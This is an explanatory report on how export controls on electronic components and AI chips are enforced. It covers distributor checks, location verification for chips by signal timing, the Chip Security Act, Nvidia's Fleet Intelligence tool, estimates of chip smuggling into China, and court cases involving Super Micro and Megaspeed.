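This obligation covers distributors but leaves a gap by exempting companies that sell only inside the EU or to partner countries, because the Commission considers the risk low. Hayes is less confident about trade within such groups of countries. He describes front companies inside them as a common means of diversion that has worried officials since the late 1990s.

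In October 2025 the United States briefly tried a much blunter measure when BIS put affiliates of Arrow, the American distributor that sells the Jetson Orin NX, on its Entity List. BIS alleged that they had facilitated purchases of American components for drones used by Iran-backed groups such as the Houthis. Exports to listed companies need a licence, which the government is likely to refuse, as Freifeld reported for Reuters. Arrow said that its units had complied fully with US rules, and less than two weeks later it announced that the government would drop the listing, according to Bloomberg's *Chip Firm Arrow Says Its Units To Be Removed from US Blacklist* (2025). BIS removed the companies on 10 November, saying that they posed no national security threat and that it had secured commitments to better compliance, as MLex's *US removes Chinese electronics company from entity list* (2025)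 summarises.

So a threat against a large distributor can apparently produce promises within weeks. Their value is harder to judge, and a government may hesitate to cut off a company with so many lawful customers. On the same day, after trade talks with China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also suspended a rule extending its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the list. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged that suspension until 10 January 2027.

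### Objections to relying on distributors

Many parts have no serial number, so a distributor cannot say which customer received a particular voltage regulator. CAR's work shows that a date or batch code can sometimes narrow the search, though it may leave several possible buyers, as it did with the three Chinese wholesalers. The distributor then knows which customers to examine more closely, but the evidence may not be enough to convict anyone. Tracking built into the product would be more precise, but is hardly worth adding to a part that costs a dollar.

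Cost is a bigger problem, as Hayes points out, for a company selling small quantities of cheap parts to many buyers. Suppose that a check costs £100 and always catches a bad order, that one order in 1,000 is bad, and that the authorities punish one in 100 of the sellers who let a bad order through. A seller who cares only about money would check an order if:

cost of check < chance the order is bad × chance of punishment × size of fine

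With these invented figures, the fine would have to exceed £10 million. Britain plans to double its maximum fines for sanctions breaches to £2 million or the full value of the breach, according to Henty in the *New Law Journal*. The threat of prison or a ruined reputation may be a stronger deterrent than the fine, but a duty to check every order thoroughly would still be hard to enforce.

If the seller investigates only suspicious orders, and one in ten of those is bad, a fine of just over £100,000 is enough. This favours Hayes's "reason to suspect" over a general duty, if sellers can spot suspicious orders cheaply. The Commission's warning signs include a newly founded customer, an address that many companies share, and a sudden surge in demand from a place with no known market for the product. A distributor could screen for some of these automatically.

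Distributors may still lack the facts they need. Hayes says the original manufacturer often has information that would expose a procurement attempt, but distributors typically cannot see it. Britain's old restriction on aircraft parts for Iran shows how such information gets lost. Because it applies to no other country, many British firms that do not trade with Iran treat the parts as uncontrolled and never record the classification. This is legal, but it can leave the next buyer unaware of the restriction, or able to claim ignorance after selling the part on.

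Manufacturers have the opposite problem. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker whose parts appeared in nearly 300 shipments in the journalists' trade data, told them it could not determine how its components had reached Russia. CAR succeeds by combining the manufacturer's records with the distributor's, but only after the weapon has landed. Hayes's control would not by itself make the two companies share records before a sale, and it would probably work better alongside a rule that required them to.

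Middlemen are also easy to replace. A company registered in Hong Kong needs no physical office there, and its owner can live elsewhere. "They can open 10 new companies every day," the sanctions barrister Alex Prezanti told journalists. *How Western Tech Entered Russia’s Drone-Production Pipeline, Before and After the Invasion* (Kiyan and Bacic, 2025) follows one Russian importer, SMT-Aylogik, which the US government linked to the production of Orlan drones. After the 2022 invasion, SMT-Aylogik lost all but one of its direct German suppliers and found new ones in China, Turkey and India. The Turkish supplier sent more than 750 recorded shipments and was still sending them in December 2023, three months after the US Treasury sanctioned it.

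SMT-Aylogik's recorded trade fell after the United States sanctioned the importer itself in May 2023, though it kept buying major Western brands through a smaller group of Asian partners. The drop may mean that Russia got fewer parts, or that other importers took some of its business. Either way, this is evidence about blacklisting companies by name, whereas an end-use control would also cover a new supplier if the exporter had reason to suspect what the goods were for.

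Hayes concedes that his proposal would not reach parts made outside the participating countries, which he calls "a significant and growing problem". It would therefore be most effective against components that Russia cannot easily replace with Chinese or domestic ones. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, says that Russia could not produce the Geran-2 without Western technology. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is even partly right, it makes sense to put pressure on the large distributors of Western chips.

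## The view that chips should carry their own location checks

Supervising distributors helps only up to the last recorded sale. After that, the exporter has little more than the buyer's word about where the goods are. To get better evidence, some researchers and members of Congress want each AI accelerator to confirm periodically that it is near the place its export licence allows. Investigators could then look into the chips that fail this check.

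Much of the appeal of on-chip checks comes from the limits of BIS, the agency that enforces the rules. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe BIS as short of money and reliant on outdated technology, and doubt that even the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for the agency's 2027 budget would fully solve the problem. BIS can inspect only a limited number of data centres, whereas an automatic check can test the same chip every day. Avellar and Grunewald consider a check worthwhile if it makes evasion more expensive, though they do not think any check is impossible to evade.

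*Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, is less favourable to the idea. It concludes that location verification would give investigators leads and impose costs on smugglers, but has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention.

### How signal timing works

A chip could simply report its position from GPS or its internet address, but a smuggler could falsify either. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new AI institutions, describes remote location verification as harder to spoof than both. The leading version relies on a physical limit, the speed at which a signal can travel. It works roughly as follows:

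1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret cryptographic key, and a registry records where that chip may operate.
2. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number as a challenge and starts a clock.
3. The chip uses its key to sign the number and sends back the reply.
4. The server checks the signature, stops the clock and converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

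The number has to be new each time, or somebody could record an old reply and play it back. The conversion is simple:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 2,000 km in 10 milliseconds. The signal has to travel there and back, so a chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 km away. It is probably closer, because cables bend and network equipment adds delay. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a Singapore server over fibre, so a chip licensed for Singapore that answers in 10 milliseconds is not in Hong Kong.

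That result depends on the assumed speed. Signals travel about 50% faster through air than through fibre, so a cautious regulator might use 300,000 km per second and draw the circle at 1,500 km instead. Avellar and Grunewald warn that unusually fast private links could make a chip seem closer than it is. Using the higher speed removes that risk but makes the check less precise.

Several landmark servers can narrow the area, since the chip must be inside all their circles. The servers need to be fairly close to the chip, because each millisecond of unexplained delay adds 100 km to the radius. CSET puts the best achievable accuracy at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not a data centre in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia.

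A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply is poor evidence that it is far away, because a congested line or an indirect route also causes delay. Smugglers cannot make a distant chip look close by adding delay, but they can make the result inconclusive. Regulators who ignore inconclusive results could therefore miss a chip in China, since its replies would look much like those of a chip in Malaysia with a bad connection.

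The check also cannot show who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent computing time from a data centre in Malaysia while the hardware stays where the licence requires. The US government responded to such rentals with separate rules in November 2026.

The location check depends on the key staying inside the chip. The server measures the distance to whatever holds the key, and it identifies the chip only by that key. If somebody copied the key to a computer near the server, that computer could send quick replies with valid signatures while the chip ran in another country. A flaw that exposed the keys of a whole product line would make the check worthless for every chip in that line. The landmark servers need protection too, because anyone who controls one can falsify its measurements.

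Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for developing the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The higher annual figure would buy 500 H100s at $25,000 each. CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". Investigating the chips that fail the location check will probably cost more than the servers, because people must do that work.

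The method also provides little information during shipping and storage, because a chip cannot answer a server until a data centre has installed it and connected it to a network. If the registry recorded when each chip should come online, a missing chip would eventually attract attention, but by then it could have been in China for months.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan US bill, would require some form of location check for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The bill covers exports from the United States, re-exports between foreign countries and transfers within them. The Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern.

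That mechanism need not be inside the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a definition in the committee's text that includes software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. On-site audits, company attestations and location signals are all possible, and the Commerce Department decides which to accept, so the act could take effect without any chip responding to a landmark server.

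Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, also compares the committee's deadlines with those of the original bill:

| Step | Bill of May 2025 | Committee text of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips need a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Commerce issues a rule on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
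| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

If the act became law in December 2026, exported chips would need a basic mechanism by December 2027, and stronger mechanisms might not be required until December 2030. These are maximum periods, so Commerce could move faster. Rehman suspects that industry pressure lengthened them.

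The reporting rule would require someone to inform BIS if a mechanism still could not confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip had not been diverted. With signal timing, a persistently slow or missing reply would be reportable, so an owner could not blame a bad connection indefinitely.

Rehman's main complaint is that the bill calls for "periodic" on-site audits, which allows surprise visits but does not require them. If a data centre had passed its chips on to China and knew the date of an audit, it could borrow other chips for the day or show the inspectors replicas. US prosecutors allege that one group used replica servers for this purpose. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment runs. They also suggest requesting a cryptographic signature from a powered-on chip, because serial-number labels can be forged.

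Another option that Avellar and Grunewald discuss needs no electronics at all. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. Data centres already swap out faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one group of 1,056 Nvidia processors. A few requests could reveal a large diversion:

chance of requesting at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − share missing)^number of requests

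If a tenth of a company's chips are missing, a random request to inspect 20 of them has an 88% chance of including at least one missing chip. But this method requires a central registry, and the committee's text permits Commerce to keep one but doesn't require it. CSET considers signal timing more robust than mail-in inspections and would use physical visits to follow up on leads.

The act would become law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first publicly supported adding a group of chip bills to it on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that House and Senate leaders had already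 agreed to include three such bills, including this one, and that Scott's approval was the last they needed. Of the other two bills, one would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict chipmaking equipment.

Leaders have agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the defence bill, but it is safest to treat its place in the final text as unconfirmed, and it is not yet law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the text of the bill dated 8 December, has nine divisions. None has a title that mentions chips or export controls, but one is called "Other Matters", so the titles do not show whether the act is included. The bill had yet to pass either chamber.

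### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says that Nvidia told him otherwise in private. He told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in the bill's passage, and chip companies have an interest in avoiding its costs.

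Both accounts may be accurate. A company's engineers could be confident of building a timing check and still doubt that it would withstand a well-funded smuggler or a hostile state. The public evidence favours Foster on whether anyone can build such a check. Developers have made a rudimentary prototype for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is working on location verification that uses communication delays. It is much less certain whether the check would withstand serious attempts to defeat it.

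The bill's flexibility also weakens the association's objection, because Commerce can accept inspections or another mechanism if signal timing works poorly. CSET recommends letting companies choose their own methods for a trial period before BIS decides whether to prescribe one. However, companies may choose whichever method is easiest to satisfy, and Commerce may never require a stronger one.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

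Nvidia has gone further on its own than the trade group's position suggests. In December 2025 it announced optional software for monitoring the performance, temperature and power use of data-centre chips. It later named the service Fleet Intelligence, and in May 2026 described how the service also checks that a chip's firmware is intact. The system uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are in authorised locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

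On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced a wider compliance programme that makes its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia says the free tool already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and that the company will continue to check customers' sites in person after delivery.

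The 100,000 figure is weak evidence about smuggling, because those customers chose to install the software and a smuggler has no reason to do so. Making the software a condition of sale addresses part of this. But Nvidia has not said when the requirement begins, which models it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. The requirement also applies only to neoclouds, so it might not cover a front company that claimed to want the servers for its own use.

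Proposals also differ on who should run such a system. Avellar and Grunewald would have chip manufacturers run the landmark servers. CSET would have BIS certify an independent third party to run them, because Nvidia would otherwise be reporting on its own customers, and each report could cost it future sales. CSET also wants a single body to track where every chip should be, even after several changes of owner. Without one, the record could end at the first resale, as it often does for the smaller components that Conflict Armament Research traces.

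Some sellers see an advantage in the checks. The BIS rules of November 2026 require licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a Malaysian hub, told Martin that the rules were "another hurdle" for honest customers, and that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped win approval. A government that can verify where chips are might approve more exports, which would give lawful buyers a reason to cooperate.

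### The fear of remote shut-off

Some buyers may worry that a chip that reports its location could also be shut down remotely. The policy proposal *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* includes remote enforcement among possible chip features and describes switching off a signal if a batch of chips were diverted. Nvidia denies that its products work this way. "There is no kill switch", the company told Reuters in a statement quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*.

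Location checks and remote shut-off are technically separate. Signal timing needs a key and a reply, and a chip can have both without giving an outsider any way to disable it. But a buyer also has to consider what Congress may require later. Foster plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, with a check before a chip could connect. For an owner who failed that check, the practical effect might be similar to a remote shut-off.

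China objects to US restrictions in general more than to signal timing. In July 2026, when lawmakers moved to put the three chip measures into the defence bill, Beijing denounced the American curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Location checks would mostly apply to chips licensed for other countries, and the data-centre companies there are the customers whose cooperation matters. If they came to distrust American hardware and had a good alternative, they could buy elsewhere, and the United States would lose both the sale and the information from the checks.

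### Which hardware the method suits

Location checks based on signal timing suit new data-centre chips because these chips rarely fail to reply. An accelerator in a rented server normally stays in one building, with power and a network connection. But an embedded AI module such as a Jetson may lawfully sit in a warehouse, travel inside a robot or run for months without a network link.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that one chip in 100 has been diverted and that diverted chips never reply. Then:

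share of missed replies due to diversion = d ÷ (d + (1 − d) × q)

Here d is the share of chips diverted and q is the share of lawful chips that fail to reply. If only 1% of lawful accelerators fail to reply, about half of all missed replies come from diverted chips, and each one is worth investigating. If half of all lawful modules are offline, only about 2% of missed replies come from diverted ones, and investigators would make around 50 enquiries to find each module worth a few hundred dollars. The registry would also help little, because owners resell modules untracked and it is hard to define a permitted location for a computer inside a delivery robot.

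Even for accelerators, the check detects diversion without stopping it. A smuggled cluster needs fast links between its own chips, but it can train a model without responding to a server abroad. BIS would then have to punish the original buyer or refuse it further chips. That would hurt a cloud company that needs the next generation of hardware much more than a front company set up for a single order, so the exporter still has to check who is buying.

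Adding the check to chips already sold would be harder still. A firmware update could add it to some older models, but the owner would have to install it, and someone holding smuggled chips has no reason to. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia supports the signed self-reporting behind Fleet Intelligence only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which came after the H100. A rule that started in December 2027 would therefore probably miss most of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had moved by the end of 2025. These chips would matter less as newer ones replaced them. If the world's total AI computing capacity doubled every year, for example, everything installed before the rule began would make up at most an eighth of the total three years later.

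## How many controlled AI chips reach China

Nobody counts smuggled chips at the border, so every total comes from a model and scattered known cases. Epoch AI published the most detailed model in April 2026. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity at the time, roughly as much as the American AI company xAI had. The estimate covers only hardware physically smuggled into China, not the capacity that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

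Epoch AI separately estimates how many smuggled chips are diverted from lawful trade outside China and how many reach users inside China, then combines the results. The two estimates should roughly agree because they describe the same chips.

### Counting chips that leave lawful trade

Epoch AI used indictments and press investigations to collect a dozen cases of alleged diversion in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts that had clearly failed. They total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nine-tenths of the H100-equivalents. The alleged diversion of servers made by Super Micro, an American manufacturer, accounts for about 141,000, and chips apparently missing from Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, account for another 111,000. The other ten cases add about 28,000.

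Some of these allegations may be false or exaggerated, and many other shipments have probably escaped notice. Leaving out the details, the calculation is:

total = alleged chips × share that reached China × accuracy of the reports ÷ detection rate

Epoch AI runs this calculation many times, drawing a random value for each uncertain quantity. It assumes the reports are about 80% accurate, with nine in ten draws falling between 61% and 94%. It also discounts the two largest cases separately, counting between half and all of the Super Micro servers and allowing that Megaspeed may have diverted nothing.

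The detection rate matters most. Epoch AI sets its median at 25%, with a 90% interval of 10% to 80% (a note in the same report gives 60% as the upper end). To see the effect, suppose that three-quarters of the Super Micro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others reached China, and that the reports are 80% accurate. That leaves about 151,000 H100-equivalents of detected smuggling, and the total depends on how much went undetected:

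| Detection rate | Total smuggled, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

These simplified figures come close to the full simulation, which has a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying the detection rate across its full range changes the total by a factor of eight, compared with about 1.5 for the accuracy of the reports.

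No direct evidence supports the 25% detection rate. Epoch AI borrowed it from research on other offences, chiefly tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%. It argues that the rate for chips should be higher than for some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. This argument is reasonable, but the analogy between chip smuggling and those offences is loose. Half of the detected volume comes from a single prosecution, and if investigators had missed it, the same method would have produced a much smaller total.

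The calculation also multiplies errors in the case list. At 80% accuracy and 25% detection, every 10,000 H100-equivalents wrongly included add 32,000 to the total.

The detection rate will also change over time. David Rybicki, a lawyer who handles export cases, says in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) that most investigations take years. Some shipments from 2025 may therefore not appear in an indictment until 2027 or later. These new cases would not by themselves show that the estimate was too low, because it already assumes that about three-quarters of the trade was still hidden.

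### Sizing the market inside China

The other method begins with the people who sell the chips in China. They advertise, because they want customers and because selling the chips there is legal, so reporters can find them. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles in a year, and then adds an allowance for chips that bypass them:

total = sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of the trade that goes through sellers

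Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150 for the number of sellers in 2024. That year the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them, while the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11. Fewer reporters covered the subject in 2025, so the range for that year is wider, at 20 to 200. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, because every diversion case it knew of involved middlemen.

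Sales per seller are much harder to estimate. The range is 204 to 12,000 chips a year, which covers both a trader selling a few dozen chips a month and a large wholesaler. For the months in 2025 when the United States restricted the H20, Epoch AI raised the upper end to 40,000 because the Financial Times reported that one reseller sold almost $400 million worth of chips in that period. The newspaper estimated the whole trade in those months at more than $1 billion.

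This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. A few very large sellers could account for most of the market, and reporters may not have met them. Sellers may also exaggerate their stock, and if one seller supplies another, the calculation could count the same chip twice.

Epoch AI then averages the two results, giving more weight to the diversion cases because indictments contain specific quantities. The average has a narrower range than either method gives alone, which is fully justified only if the two methods' errors are independent. But both methods rely heavily on what a small number of journalists found, and five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence, so the real range of uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

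### How the estimate compares with others

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, had estimated the trade a year earlier. Its model covers smuggling by shell companies that buy small numbers of chips from resellers, and by real cloud companies that order in bulk and send some of the chips on to China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

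As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk, extended the CNAS figure to 2025. Epoch AI sets the estimates side by side, with 90% intervals in brackets:

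| | CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.29 million) |
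| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.59 million) |

Epoch AI's total for 2024 and 2025 is about 23% higher than the other estimates in number of chips, but 47% higher in computing capacity. The gap in capacity is larger because Epoch AI assumes more H100s and H200s and fewer of the older A100s for 2024, and assumes that roughly half the chips in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The Super Micro indictment supports this, as does the Financial Times, which described the Blackwell B200 as the most widely available model on the Chinese grey market.

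Two of the three estimates draw on the third, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. ChinaTalk's estimate began with the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS, including the ranges for sellers and sales. If CNAS misjudged the typical seller, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

The estimates agree that the trade grew. Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, while their total computing capacity tripled. It attributes part of the rise to the temporary restriction on the H20, which gave Chinese buyers more reason to buy smuggled chips. Epoch AI does not predict whether the growth will continue, because the United States has since loosened some controls and prosecutors have disrupted several large smuggling operations.

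### The share of China's computing capacity

Epoch AI describes the alleged cases, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, as a quarter of what China bought legally or made at home. That implies a lawful supply of about 1.2 million. The smuggled share of the total is then:

share = smuggled ÷ (smuggled + 1.2 million)

| Estimate | Smuggled H100-equivalents | China's total | Smuggled share |
|---|---|---|---|
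| Low | 290,000 | 1.49 million | 19% |
| Median | 660,000 | 1.86 million | 35% |
| High | 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 57% |

Smuggling is a useful supplement to lawful supply at the low estimate and China's main source of AI computing capacity at the high one. The lawful supply is also uncertain, but this matters less. Smuggling's median share would be 40% if the lawful supply were 1 million and 31% if it were 1.5 million.

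CNAS estimated a much lower share for 2024 alone, with medians of 10% of the capacity that China acquired for training AI models and 6% of the capacity for running them. These ranges were also wide, reaching 40% and 30% respectively. The largest alleged diversions came in 2025, so a lower figure for 2024 is not surprising.

Without smuggling, China would have had less capacity, but not a full 35% less, because some buyers would have settled for Chinese chips or for weaker Nvidia models that they could import legally. These were poorer substitutes. Of 22 notable AI models developed entirely in China by 2025 for which CNAS had hardware data, only two were trained on Chinese chips. The developers of the other 20 could have used Nvidia chips bought lawfully before the rules changed, or versions made to comply with the rules, so those models are not evidence of smuggling.

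### Super Micro and Megaspeed in court

The Super Micro case became public on 19 March 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert servers to China through false documents and a pass-through company. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a Super Micro co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who managed sales from its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside contractor. The company said that it was not a defendant and that the alleged conduct broke its policies. It put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun.

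Prosecutors value the servers in the scheme at about $2.5 billion. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China, all in April and May 2025, though it also alleges that most of the pass-through company's orders went there. The figure of 80,000 chips is Epoch AI's own conversion from dollars. At eight chips to a server, a common arrangement, that would be 10,000 servers, but an FBI official quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice announcement spoke only of "hundreds". The official may have been speaking loosely, but the number of chips is less certain than the dollar value.

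The Justice Department alleges that the defendants also showed inspectors "non-working, physical replicas" of servers that had already gone to China (*CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips*, 2026).

The public charges did not involve Megaspeed until 8 December 2026, when prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces an earlier one. The new indictment adds a Chinese businessman, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to the case, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). He allegedly used his own companies to hide that his orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) also reports the department's claim that one of his companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems.

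Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), a summary of the indictment and of reports by larger outlets, gives the alleged sequence of events:

1. In late February 2025 the server maker's compliance staff put a hold on Megaspeed.
2. Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the company's checks. Liaw then asked him to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers for Shao, and said in a text message that the real buyer was Megaspeed.
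3. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list.
4. In July 2025 Liaw wrote to Shao: "Boss, can you quickly order 256 servers?"

On this account, the compliance staff identified the right customer and stopped selling to it, but a senior colleague bypassed them. Better screening of buyers would not have helped much, because the person who allegedly arranged the order already knew who it was for.

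Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 (Freifeld, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). His plea is the best confirmation so far that a diversion scheme existed, but it proves nothing against the others. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court first set his trial for 2 November (Tom's Hardware, *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars*), but he was still awaiting it in December. Patel gives the new date as March 2027 (*Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Chang and Shao are fugitives. Megaspeed has said that it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and is conducting an internal inquiry.

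The figure of 111,000 H100-equivalents for Megaspeed comes from press reports, not from the indictment. According to these reports, the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 could be in China, in storage or at a site that Nvidia did not visit. Nvidia's count could also be too high if replicas can fool inspectors, although nobody has publicly accused Megaspeed of using them.

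The December charges give one reason to raise the national estimate and one to lower it. They make it more likely that Megaspeed diverted chips, which Epoch AI had treated as doubtful. But Epoch AI had also treated Megaspeed and Super Micro's pass-through customer as unconnected, and if some of the servers were Megaspeed's, Epoch AI may have counted them twice. The overlap is probably modest, because the figure of 50,000 missing chips comes from Megaspeed's own import records, while the alleged orders went through other companies.

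Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after revelations of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks later, Inquisitr reports. Huang told a Senate committee that the relationship had continued after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026). He also testified that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted chips. The charges do not accuse Nvidia or Huang of involvement, and the attorney general has said there is no evidence that Huang broke the law.

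The affair matters for estimates of smuggling because Nvidia decides which customers to inspect, carries out the inspections and holds the results. It strengthens the case for giving that work to an independent party, as CSET proposes for location checks.

### Other cases and the trade in small lots

Most of the remaining cases are far smaller, and few have led to a conviction. The first conviction came in December 2025, when prosecutors in Texas announced that Alan Hao Hsu, who ran the shell company Hao Global, had pleaded guilty. Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) values the scheme at more than $160 million. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 H100s believed, according to the plea deal, to have reached China.

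In October 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company, accusing him of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. If those servers held as much computing capacity per dollar as Super Micro's, they would amount to about 17,000 H100-equivalents, more than in all but two of the cases on Epoch AI's list.

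| Case | What the authorities allege | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro and Megaspeed, New York | About $2.5 billion of servers diverted | One guilty plea; one defendant awaiting trial; two fugitives (December 2026) |
| California company owner | More than $300 million of servers smuggled | Arrested (October 2026) |
| Singapore servers | Fraud over servers worth $390 million, possibly diverted | Three people charged (February 2025) |
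| Hao Global, Texas | More than $160 million of chips in the scheme | Guilty plea by Hsu (December 2025) |
| Orders through Thailand | Two attempts to buy servers, the first for $170 million; both failed | Three people arrested; formal charges due by June (May 2026) |
| Florida property company | 400 A100s shipped; two more attempts stopped | Government seeking forfeiture of 50 H200s (May 2026) |

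The Thai case, which Gerut describes from court records, is a counterexample to Super Micro's. Three people allegedly named a false end user in Thailand when they tried to buy 750 servers in October 2023. Of those servers, 600 had chips that needed a licence for China. One company's compliance controls stopped the order, and a later attempt to buy 500 servers also failed. Epoch AI's list rightly leaves out failed attempts, but these show that some checks work. Nobody knows how many other orders failed because of sellers' questions.

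Smaller quantities get through by many other routes. C4ADS (2026), a report by an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identifies in Chinese government records at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were worth $1.7 million and were part of much larger contracts. Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

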